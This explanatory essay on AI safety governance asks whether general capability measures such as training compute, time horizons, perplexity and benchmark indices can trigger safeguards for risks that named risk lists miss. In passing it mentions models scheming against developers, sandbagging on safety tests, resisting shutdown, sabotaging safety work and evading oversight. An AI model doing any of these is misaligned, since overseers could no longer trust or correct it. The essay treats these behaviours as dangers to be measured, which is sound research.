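# General capability measures as triggers for AI risks that no list names

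## Risk lists, triggers and general measures of capability

Frontier AI safety rules are the laws and company policies that determine which AI models need extra care before their developers train them further or release them. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea of a company safety policy in 2023, and the first company adopted one that September. Sixteen developers promised to write such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined them later. Twelve companies had published one by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Legislators have since taken up the idea in California, where Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic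 risk.

Most of these rules work through triggers. A trigger is a rule that imposes a duty once a measure passes a cutoff. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), the measure in the European Union's AI Act is the amount of computation used in training, the cutoff is 10²⁵ operations, and the duties include testing the model and reporting serious incidents. Writers on the subject usually call a measure and its cutoff together a "threshold".

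### What the lists name, and why they are short

Most company policies measure a model's ability to help with or carry out specific, named kinds of harm. A risk list is a fixed set of named dangers, or dangerous abilities, that a law or policy tests for. METR found that three entries appear most often: help with biological weapons (many policies add chemical, radiological and nuclear ones), cyberattacks, and automated AI research, in which AI does or greatly speeds up the work of AI developers. The lists otherwise differ. Meta's covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, has a very different list that includes malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination.

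The entries are more exact than their names suggest. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two cutoffs for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches "High" if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without a human. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing a model at High, and at Critical it must stop further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate. The framework also sets High and Critical cutoffs for cyberattacks, and in September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at that Critical cutoff for the first time.

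OpenAI deliberately limits its list to three tracked categories. It believes that only "a limited number" of AI capabilities could create new risks of severe harm, and a capability must meet five criteria to be tracked. Someone must be able to identify a causal path from the capability to the harm. Evaluators must have, or be able to build, tests that closely track the potential for that harm. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be new, meaning that nobody could cause it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021. Finally, the harm must be either immediate or irreparable.

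The first two tests make sense for anyone who has to run evaluations, since an evaluator needs a path to harm in mind to know what to test for. But they also limit the list to dangers that somebody already understands. Koessler and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from risk management theory. They argue that mapping every path from a general-purpose technology to harm is extremely difficult, so developers may have to begin with a few key scenarios.

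OpenAI knew early on that its list was incomplete. In the first version of its framework, issued in December 2023, it promised a workstream for finding new categories of risk, the "unknown unknowns". The 2025 version names some dangers that fail one or more of the five tests in a second tier of "Research Categories", which have no cutoffs of their own. This tier includes nuclear and radiological weapons, a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on safety tests).

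An unlisted risk is a serious danger that the relevant list did not name when it was written. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the example of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims while hiding this from its developers. When OpenAI published its first framework in 2023, GPT-4 was the latest model available to the public. Later models such as o1 showed signs of scheming, and the framework had no category for it. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, but the gap was real, and OpenAI's 2025 version included deception of this kind among its Research Categories. However, researchers had written about deceptive models for years before the first framework, so scheming was a known danger that the list left out. A danger that nobody has thought of would be a harder case.

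Whether a risk counts as unlisted also depends on whose list one reads, and when. Google DeepMind's list includes harmful manipulation, but OpenAI's three tracked categories do not. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026 that addresses Californian and European legal requirements, has headings for both manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework, so the main list may soon change too.

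Revising a risk list helps only after someone has noticed the danger. Rule-makers could instead measure how capable a model is overall, without naming dangers. A general capability measure is meant to track a model's overall ability rather than one specific hazard. A catch-all trigger is one that rule-makers set on such a measure to cover unlisted risks. Can a general measure cover the risks that a list leaves out?

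### Thresholds on compute, capability and risk

The answer depends partly on what a threshold measures. A compute threshold is a number of operations used in training, a capability threshold is something a model can do, and a risk threshold is how likely a harm of a given size may become before someone has to act.

Older industries often use risk thresholds. In American aviation, Koessler and colleagues report, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. A similar threshold for AI might be that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage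 points. Nobody can yet estimate that chance reliably. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, points out in its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that aviation has a long record of failures and well-understood failure modes, while AI lacks the historical data and may fail in unprecedented ways.

Capability is easier to test than risk and serves as a proxy for it, but an imperfect one, because harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, what resources they have and how well society has prepared. Compute is easier still to assess, since a developer can forecast it early in development. But compute indicates risk only through capability, so errors in predicting capability from compute add to errors in predicting risk from capability. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend a different use for each type of threshold. Compute thresholds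 should be a first filter to select models for closer study. Capability thresholds should be the main trigger for safety measures. Risk thresholds should help determine where to set the capability thresholds, and should play a larger part in decisions if risk estimates improve. Company practice is close to this advice at least on capability thresholds, which the Frontier Model Forum finds are the most common type in company frameworks.

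A risk threshold does not solve the problem of an incomplete list, even though a death counts the same whatever caused it. Whoever sets the threshold must first decide which scenarios are in scope, and the estimate then covers only the paths from the model to harm that someone has traced. Compute thresholds avoid this problem because one can count operations without any theory of harm. Most capability thresholds concern a named hazard, but a developer can also set one on overall ability.

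### General measures and their two kinds of error

Three general measures matter most in current rules and proposals.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Models trained with more compute have so far tended to be more capable, which is why lawmakers have used this measure.

A model's time horizon is the length of task that it should complete with a given probability, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a human expert would need for it. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed at about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours.

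Most risk lists already include automated AI research, but the extent of the automation can also serve as a general measure of capability. This is because, as OpenAI warns, a major acceleration of AI research could bring new capabilities and risks faster than the company's oversight can identify them.

A newer candidate is perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a measure that all developers could share. His argument is purely a catch-all one. He expects further transformative abilities as models reach a certain range of scores, but does not know what they will be, and adds that "we may not be testing for them today". Under his proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until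 they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. The proposal does not yet specify a cutoff.

Davidmanheim (2026) objected the same day in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Language models process text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Smaller pieces are easier to predict, so the perplexity per token is lower, and a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models much nearer to any common limit. Scoring per character of text would remove this particular distortion, but any cutoff that binds several companies still needs a measure that means the same thing at each of them.

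Any trigger can miss a dangerous model or raise a false alarm by flagging a harmless one. The Frontier Model Forum describes both errors in the case of compute, where a cutoff may leave out small models with harmful abilities while giving evaluators too many large models that have only benign ones. Lowering the cutoff reduces misses but adds false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both requires a better measure or several measures together.

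### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* combines several general measures of capability. It is a fill-in-the-blanks draft policy for developers whose models are well behind the best. METR's index page, *Published company policies*, labels it an illustration, not a recommendation.

METR's template is meant to save effort. A thorough test for weapons assistance may require giving non-experts safe tasks that resemble weapons work and comparing how they do with and without the model's help, which is a lot to ask of a small company with a mediocre model. The template therefore sets out two regimes. The light one consists mostly of benchmarks, or standard sets of scored questions or tasks, that take little effort to run. The full one requires intensive evaluations, protection against theft of the model and, where safeguards fall short,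 a halt to development. A developer stays in the light regime only while its models meet three conditions. If they fail to meet any one of these, the full regime applies immediately.

The first condition is a general capability threshold. The developer chooses ordinary benchmarks, sets a cutoff for each, and must show that its model falls short of every cutoff. METR's examples are MMLU and SimpleQA for question answering, MATH for mathematics and HumanEval for programming. METR leaves the cutoffs blank but wants them conservatively below the best results of early 2024, and it gives reference scores as a guide. A May 2024 version of GPT-4o, for example, got 85.7% on MMLU and 76.6% on MATH. None of these benchmarks is about weapons or hacking. A model that does well on them sets off the trigger whatever its abilities could be used for, so this is the only one of the three conditions that could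 catch a model with an unlisted danger.

The "pre-hazard" thresholds also use inexpensive benchmarks, but each covers one of the listed dangers. For biology, METR suggests two tests on laboratory protocols. Human experts score 79% on ProtocolQA and GPT-4o scores 57.4%; on BioLP-Bench, the average expert scores 38.4% and GPT-4o 20%. For cyberattacks, METR suggests a test of finding security flaws in software, and for automated AI research, a programming test. The cutoffs should be significantly below the scores of both the experts and the reference models. These thresholds help protect against models with uneven abilities. If a developer trains a model of modest general ability heavily on hacking, its MMLU score may barely change, and the general threshold would miss it.

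The last condition is that the developer must not have trained the model specially on chemical or biological data, such as gene and protein sequences. METR includes it because the other two conditions cover only the model's outputs. A model trained on such data might be unable to read English, in which case it would fail both MMLU and ProtocolQA and appear harmless, even though it might be useful to someone designing a pathogen. METR warns that these biological design tools may need evaluations that the template does not include.

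A dangerous model escapes only if it passes all three conditions. This rule also produces more false alarms, because a harmless model that fails any one of them places the full burden on its developer. METR accepts this, asking for cutoffs that err on the side of safety and conceding that simple benchmarks are "only an approximate proxy" for risky capabilities. Fixed cutoffs also become outdated. The template's own reference scores include 91.8% on MMLU for o1, a later model than GPT-4o, and by late 2026 a cutoff set at the early-2024 frontier would flag many models that nobody considers near the frontier.

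General measures still have a role within the full regime. The developer must repeat the intensive evaluations for any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one it evaluated, where effective compute is training compute adjusted for how efficiently the methods turn it into capability. It must also repeat them every six months, because improvements made after training can raise a model's abilities. METR also allows a developer to argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability by comparing its general capabilities with those of a model that evaluators have already examined. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes this sort of comparison as common, though its example uses biology benchmarks to judge biological risk, which is a more direct inference than judging a specific danger from general capabilities.

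Whatever benchmarks it uses, the general threshold can identify a dangerous model without ensuring that evaluators test for the right danger. When a broadly capable model crosses the threshold, evaluators under the full regime check whether it can help with chemical and biological weapons, carry out advanced cyberattacks or automate AI research. They also check for any additional hazards the developer has listed. If the model's danger is something else, they may not test for it.

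## How a general measure could catch a danger nobody listed

Supporters of catch-all triggers accept that an alarm may not show which danger to test for, because a risk list gives no warning of a danger that is not on it. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want governments to be able to halt large training runs worldwide. They rejected tests for dangerous capabilities as the trigger because these tests "fail to address unknown failure modes", and chose training compute instead. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, similarly worry that a set of capability tests can look exhaustive when it is not.

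A catch-all trigger works only if four premises hold:

1. The measure tracks overall capability.
2. As overall capability rises, the unlisted dangerous ability comes with it.
3. That ability creates a risk of serious harm.
4. The trigger goes off early enough for someone to act.

If any of these premises is false, the trigger may miss the danger, go off when there is no danger, or go off too late. The premises can't be checked directly for an unforeseen danger, so the evidence has to come from known dangers, on the assumption that unknown ones will resemble them.

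### Tracking overall capability

The forum post *there is no iq for ai* argues that people who reason about AI progress rely on a vague notion of overall capability, a machine IQ, that matches no real quantity. Its author asks what the axes measure in two graphs of AI progress. The candidates include the size of the largest models, economic growth and FLOP, but none is what the people who drew the graphs had in mind.

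A trigger can work with any number that is usually higher for models that can do more, even if that number isn't a true scale of intelligence and sometimes puts two similar models in the wrong order. Whether such a number exists depends on how closely models' scores on different tests rise and fall together, which researchers can measure.

Training compute has its own problems. Heim and Koessler add a step between compute and capability in the chain that leads to risk. More compute lowers a model's loss (its error in predicting data), and lower loss tends to bring more capability. This link is also imperfect. For example, larger models did worse than smaller ones on some tasks, although further scaling reversed the trend in some of these cases.

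Capability also increasingly depends on what happens after the main training run. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points to the growing importance of reinforcement learning, a separate kind of training, and of the compute used to run a finished model. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute rules and finds that none imposes a duty based on the compute used to run a model. Hooker, a critic quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing".

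Heim and Koessler reply that later improvements add a limited amount, equivalent by their estimate to up to 5 to 20 times the training compute. They did not expect this to bring a model level with others trained on orders of magnitude more compute. But a factor of 20 is large for a fixed cutoff, given that the European cutoff of 10²⁵ operations and the 10²⁶ in a 2023 American executive order are only a factor of ten apart.

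These objections apply more to compute than to general measures as a whole. A time horizon or a benchmark score reflects improvements from any source, if testers run the model as skilfully as its users will. However, testers need a finished or partly trained model, and a developer can design one that does badly on the tests but keeps the abilities they are supposed to measure.

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes a trade-off between how well a measure predicts risk and how easy it is to take. It finds that some researchers support compute thresholds, some would avoid them, and others would use them only alongside measures more closely tied to risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends using compute at most as an easy first screen.

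Al Ramiah and colleagues propose keeping compute as the trigger and using capability tests to update its cutoff. Regulators would adjust the cutoff whenever a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. The tests would cover a broad range of abilities, because tests for particular dangers would have the same gaps as a risk list.

### Three routes from general ability to a danger

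If a measure tracks overall capability, a rise in it could bring a dangerous ability that nobody had in mind. This could happen in three ways, and a trigger can fail differently in each.

One reason a general measure could catch an unlisted danger is that larger training runs and better methods improve many abilities at once. A dangerous ability may therefore rise along with harmless ones, even if neither depends on the other. For example, when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported testing whether its models could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This is a step in designing gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic had not explicitly trained its models for the task, yet Mythos-class models did better than sophisticated AI systems built for work on proteins.

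Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Partly because of results like this one, it decided to block most biology and chemistry requests on the public version of the model. The ability seems to have come from general progress, as the catch-all argument requires. However, Anthropic had already named biology as a concern, so its staff had a reason to run the test. They might not have tested for a danger that no one had listed.

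A shared cause also allows exceptions. A general trigger would miss the specialised biological models for which METR's template has a separate condition.

The danger may also have a prerequisite, a general skill that a model needs before it can pose the danger at all. A model that loses track of its plans after ten minutes cannot run a covert operation for a month, whatever its aim. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, discusses "tripwires", or capabilities that should set off strong safeguards. He suggests that some tripwires could cover planning, coordination and evasion of oversight. Models that are good at these could work together on large operations, with risks that are hard to predict.

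Karnofsky already recommends testing for the prerequisites of known dangers. Evaluators would first describe the hardest test that is practical to run, such as having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a biological weapon. They would then design tests that are easier to run, covering skills a model would need to pass the hard one. A model that fails an easier test probably lacks the dangerous ability, but one that passes may or may not have it.

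If a danger requires a certain skill, a trigger based on that skill could catch every case if the cutoff is low enough, but it could also raise many false alarms. However, nobody can be sure that an unknown danger requires a particular skill. Karnofsky notes that a model without broad hacking ability might still excel at finding flaws in software. A human attacker could then do the planning that the model cannot, and a trigger based on long planning would miss the danger.

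The last route is production, in which the measured ability is used to create other abilities. The main example is automated AI research. A model that can do the work of AI developers may have no other dangerous ability, but it could help build successors with abilities that no list covers. This risk is a large part of Karnofsky's case for a tripwire on AI research.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) separates the risks of rapid progress from the risks of automating AI research, such as weaker human oversight and AI agents that sabotage safety work. The difference affects how much warning a trigger can give. Oversight may weaken as soon as a developer hands its research over to AI. But if the danger lies in a later model, a trigger on the present model can go off before the dangerous one exists.

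### A worked example of misses and false alarms

The shared-cause route is the easiest to put into numbers. The illustrative model below uses no values from real AI systems.

Suppose that every AI model has a general ability g and, for one particular hazard, a specific ability s. Both are independent standard normal variables: each has an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and knowing one is no help in predicting the other. The model's ability to cause the hazard is

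h = r·g + √(1 − r²)·s

Here r is the correlation between general ability, g, and hazard ability, h. They are identical if r is 1 and unrelated if r is 0. The square root keeps h on the same scale as g for any r. A model is dangerous if h is above 2, and the trigger goes off if g is above 2. About 2.3% of models are above each threshold.

For a given g, a model is dangerous if its specific ability, s, exceeds (2 − r·g) / √(1 − r²). With r = 0.5, an average model (g = 0) is dangerous if its s is above 2.31, which is true of about 1% of such models. For a model exactly at the trigger, the threshold falls to 1.15, and about 12% exceed it. The table gives these chances for two values of r, then the counts that would result in a population of 100,000 models, rounded to the nearest five.

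| | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an average model (g = 0) is dangerous | 1% | 0.04% |
| Chance that a model at the trigger (g = 2) is dangerous | 12% | 25% |
| Chance that a model well above it (g = 3) is dangerous | 28% | 75% |
| Models that set off the trigger | 2,275 | 2,275 |
| Dangerous models caught | 405 | 980 |
| Dangerous models missed | 1,870 | 1,295 |
| False alarms | 1,870 | 1,295 |

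Even with a correlation of 0.8, the trigger misses more than half of the dangerous models, and with 0.5 it misses about four in five, because so many models are below the trigger. An average model is very unlikely to be dangerous, but with a correlation of 0.5, a model at the trigger is only about 12 times as likely to be. With 0.8, it is almost 600 times as likely. Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.8 reduces the number of dangerous models with below-average general ability from about 200 to about three. A general trigger can therefore leave out small models if the correlation is high, but not if it is moderate.

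False alarms are common at high g for a different reason. A model at the trigger has a high g but typically only an average s. Three out of four such models are harmless at r = 0.8, and seven out of eight are harmless at r = 0.5. False alarms become less likely further above the trigger, but at r = 0.5 most models are still harmless even at g = 3.

Lowering the cutoff catches more dangerous models but also raises many more false alarms. With r = 0.5, moving the trigger from g = 2 to g = 1 would catch 58% of the dangerous models instead of 18%, but false alarms would rise from 1,870 to about 14,500. That could be tolerable if the trigger led only to a report or a short inspection, but not if it halted development. Heim and Koessler apply the same principle to compute, arguing that cruder measures should trigger lighter and less final duties.

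The example also shows how a chain of imperfect links weakens a rule. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 between compute and loss, between loss and capability, and between capability and risk. If the errors at each step are independent, the correlation between compute and risk is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5, which is low enough to move a rule from the right-hand column of the table to the left.

A catch-all trigger covers many possible dangers, an advantage the table leaves out. Suppose there are ten hazards, each with its own independent specific ability and each with r = 0.5. A model at the trigger then has a 73% chance of being dangerous in at least one way, compared with 12% for a single hazard. But the chance for an average model also rises, from 1% to about 10%, and the trigger misses all the dangerous models in that group.

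The example relies on two assumptions. The first is that specific ability is a matter of luck, but a developer can raise s on purpose by training a model heavily in one field. The second is that r is known. Researchers can estimate r for a danger they have tests for, but for an unlisted danger they have to assume that r is about the same.

### One model with two levels of risk

Even when the trigger finds a model with a dangerous ability, the size of the risk remains uncertain. Koessler and colleagues stress that capability is only a proxy for risk, because harm also depends on the people who might misuse a model and on society's defences. Heim and Koessler add that much depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Karnofsky writes that "No AI risk is only about AI" and notes that restrictions on DNA synthesis could make AI-assisted biological weapons less of a threat. He also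 suggests that early losses from AI-assisted fraud might lead banks to improve their defences before the damage became very large.

The developer's own decisions also matter. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of their technical report, Mowshowitz (2026) describes Mythos's more permissive safeguards as the only difference.

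In June, Anthropic introduced Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. It gave Fable 5 a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that detect possible misuse. They looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities, and passed these to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A measure of the underlying model gives the same result for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even though their risks are different. The two have the same training compute, the same perplexity and, if testers turn the safeguards off, the same time horizon.

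When Anthropic set the classifiers to block requests outright, Fable 5 made no progress on tests of offensive hacking, although nobody in those tests tried to evade the safeguards. More than 95% of ordinary sessions never set off a classifier, and in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5.

Safeguards can also change while the model stays the same. Poireault (2026) reported in July, in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, that both models returned with stronger safeguards after US export controls had interrupted access to them. Constantin (2026) reports, in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, that in August Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Neither change would affect a measure of the underlying model.

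Safeguards can lower a model's test scores if testers leave them on. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, pointed out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, because Fable's cybersecurity safeguards had interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A rule that relies on test scores therefore has to specify whether testers should turn safeguards off. For a capability trigger, turning them off makes more sense, because someone might find a way around them or steal the model.

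Several proposals would add release conditions to the rules. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that thresholds for misuse should start from expected harm and account for how a developer releases the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) objects that current thresholds specify what developers must do as capability rises but barely address who may obtain that capability. It proposes using the same thresholds and evaluations to assign models to access tiers.

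For an unlisted danger, though, an identical reading for Fable and Mythos may be less misleading than it looks. Fable's classifiers cover named subjects, so if the underlying model had a dangerous ability in another field, they would probably miss requests for it, and Fable would be as useful to an attacker as Mythos. Fable might even pose the greater risk, since anyone can use it, while Anthropic vets the users of Mythos. The two would also share any danger that came from the model's own aims. Anthropic expected Fable 5 to be about as well aligned as Mythos 5 because they are the same model. Safeguards designed around a list of risks have the same gaps as the list, but limits on who can use a model offer some protection against unlisted dangers.

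### Whether the trigger leaves time to act

Compute can serve as an early trigger because developers can estimate it from the model's design and the amount of data before training begins. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that people often learn of a model's capabilities only after training, or even after release. A compute threshold can prompt an audit before the run starts, and can also prompt a developer to protect the model against theft during training, which is useful whatever the danger turns out to be.

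A compute cutoff gives more notice the further it is below the level at which a danger appears. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that the compute used to train notable models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a cutoff at a tenth of the level at which a danger appears would give about 20 months' notice. But one developer could increase its compute tenfold in a single run, and better training methods would also shorten the notice. Nobody knows the level at which an unlisted danger appears. Heim and Koessler discuss one answer, which is to set the cutoff just above the most compute anyone has used so far, because models beyond that point are the most likely to have abilities that nobody predicted.

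Sudden jumps in ability are harder to deal with. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one limitation of its misalignment assessment that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". If a model passes a capability cutoff and gains the dangerous ability in the same training run, the trigger gives no advance warning.

Mowshowitz has a similar concern about tests for biological threats. Mythos 5.2 did only modestly better than earlier models, and he agreed with Anthropic that it had not reached the next threshold. But he expects someone will eventually find a way to overcome these models' weaknesses, and he is not convinced that Anthropic's methods would catch such a step change in advance. Anthropic already knows about this danger and tests for it with experts who know what to look for, so the chance of catching an unlisted danger is presumably lower.

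Some jumps may come from the scoring. Heim and Koessler explain that a test that gives credit only for a completely right answer can show a sudden jump even if the skill has improved steadily. A finer measure might reveal the improvement earlier, but they caution that finding the right one is a complex problem. For an unlisted danger, evaluators would not know which skill to measure.

The production route may offer more usable warning signs. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes a warning sign that would appear when AI had doubled the pace of progress, before the pace tripled. If progress accelerated very suddenly, there would be little time between the two, so Forethought adds a second sign, that AI can do enough AI research tasks on its own that it might soon triple the pace of software progress. A developer that detects either sign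 should pause unless it has already adopted protective measures.

The additional sign could give earlier notice because evaluators can test a model's abilities before the pace of research changes. But this works only because Forethought knows which ability would cause the acceleration. When a danger arises through a shared cause, nobody knows which ability to watch, so the main way to gain time is to lower the cutoff and accept more false alarms.

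## Whether safe and dangerous abilities rise together

In the worked example above, the correlation r between general ability and the ability to cause a particular harm was an assumption. Researchers can estimate r for real models because many models have been run on the same tests, and a few of those tests cover dangerous knowledge or skills.

### The search for a general factor

Most of this research uses factor analysis, a method from the study of human intelligence. People who do well on verbal tests also tend to do well on tests of memory and spatial skill, and psychologists describe this pattern using a general factor common to all the tests. Studies of AI apply the same method to models' scores on benchmarks. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, describe the aim as separating the variation that benchmarks share from the variation specific to each one.

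The researcher starts with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, puts the columns on the same scale, and calculates how strongly each pair of columns correlates. The next step is to find a small number of hidden variables, or factors, that would produce those correlations. With a single factor, a model's score on a benchmark is

score = λ·g + e

In this equation, g is the model's general ability, the loading λ is how strongly the benchmark depends on g, and e is everything specific to that benchmark. If scores and g both have a standard deviation of one, λ is the correlation between them and λ² is the share of the variance in scores that g explains. Two benchmarks with loadings of 0.8 would have a correlation of 0.64. The equation has the same form as the one for hazard ability in the worked example, so the loading of a hazard test is an estimate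 of r.

Early studies disagreed about the number of factors. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). They concluded that the capabilities of language models are "not monolithic", but their data covered only 29 models and their statistical model fitted it poorly.

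Their results also matter for perplexity, the measure of text prediction that OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed as a basis for common limits. The language-modelling factor had a correlation of only 0.22 with reasoning, which was not clearly different from zero in such a small sample. Models tuned to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) argues that perplexity was a good proxy for capability in early language models, but that later stages of training have made it unsuitable. Developers could measure perplexity before those stages, but they would then miss whatever the later training adds.

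Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found one strong general factor and a weaker one for knowledge and reading. The average correlation between their tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of people. The average loading on the general factor was 0.81, close to the higher value of r in the worked example. However, nine of their 12 tests came from one benchmark, MMLU, and they acknowledge that a narrow set of tests may have inflated the general factor.

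In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) studied 21 model families, each a set of models of different sizes that a developer had built in a similar way. Within a family, general capability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but some families got more capability than others from the same compute. They also used ordinary benchmarks to predict how well models would do as agents, which work through tasks in many steps. A formula they fitted only to models weaker than GPT-3.5 accurately predicted GPT-4's performance. This is encouraging for catch-all triggers, because simple tests predicted a more complex ability than the ones they measured.

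Studies of newer models mostly support a single dominant factor. All ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) had loadings above 0.76 on a single factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports an even stronger general factor, but from only 19 models. It also found almost no correlation (0.04) between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge.

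The latest replication, *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, August 2026), used scores that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had collected under uniform conditions. The scores covered 421 model configurations, counting one model at two reasoning settings as two, and 96 of these had results on all 12 benchmarks. All the benchmarks correlated positively with one another, and the standard statistical rules pointed to one factor.

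| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% (three factors together) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% (general factor) |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% (first component) |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% (one factor) |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% (first component) |
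| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% (first component) |

The percentages are only roughly comparable. The "components" come from principal component analysis, a related method that finds the weighted sum of scores with the most variance. A component can also include variance specific to a single benchmark, so a component's percentage tends to be higher than a factor's.

The number of factors also depends on the rule for deciding how many to keep. Zhu writes that Maimon and colleagues used a less strict rule and found eight factors in the results of 60 models on 44 benchmarks.

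### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A capability index is a single score computed from a model's results on many benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes one called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). An average of benchmark scores would not work well over long periods, because few models from different years have taken the same tests. Leading models also soon get nearly everything right on an old benchmark, while early models get almost nothing right on a new one.

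Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. It resembles item response theory, which puts the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions on one scale. The simplest version gives each question only a difficulty. A common extension adds a slope, which represents how sharply the question separates weaker test takers from stronger ones. Ho and colleagues use a slope too, but they apply the method to whole benchmarks because results on individual questions are often unavailable. Their formula is

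score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model should score 73% if its capability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% if it is two units above. With a slope of 2, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 88%.

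This formula lets researchers compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose three benchmarks have a slope of 1, and the easiest has a difficulty of 0. An old model scores 73% on it, so its capability is 1. The same model scores 50% on a medium benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is also 1. A newer model has never taken the easy benchmark but scores 73% on the medium one, so its capability is 2. If it then scores 50% on a hard benchmark, that benchmark has a difficulty of 2, and researchers can compare models tested only on the hard benchmark with the old model.

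The real calculation estimates every capability, difficulty and slope at once, choosing the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the actual ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and they left out models with results on fewer than four benchmarks. The formula doesn't determine where zero falls on the scale or how large a unit is, so they gave the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

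One number per model predicts benchmark results fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variance on average. It also explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of models' time horizons, so two quite different general measures rank models similarly. Researchers can also use changes in this number to check whether progress is speeding up.

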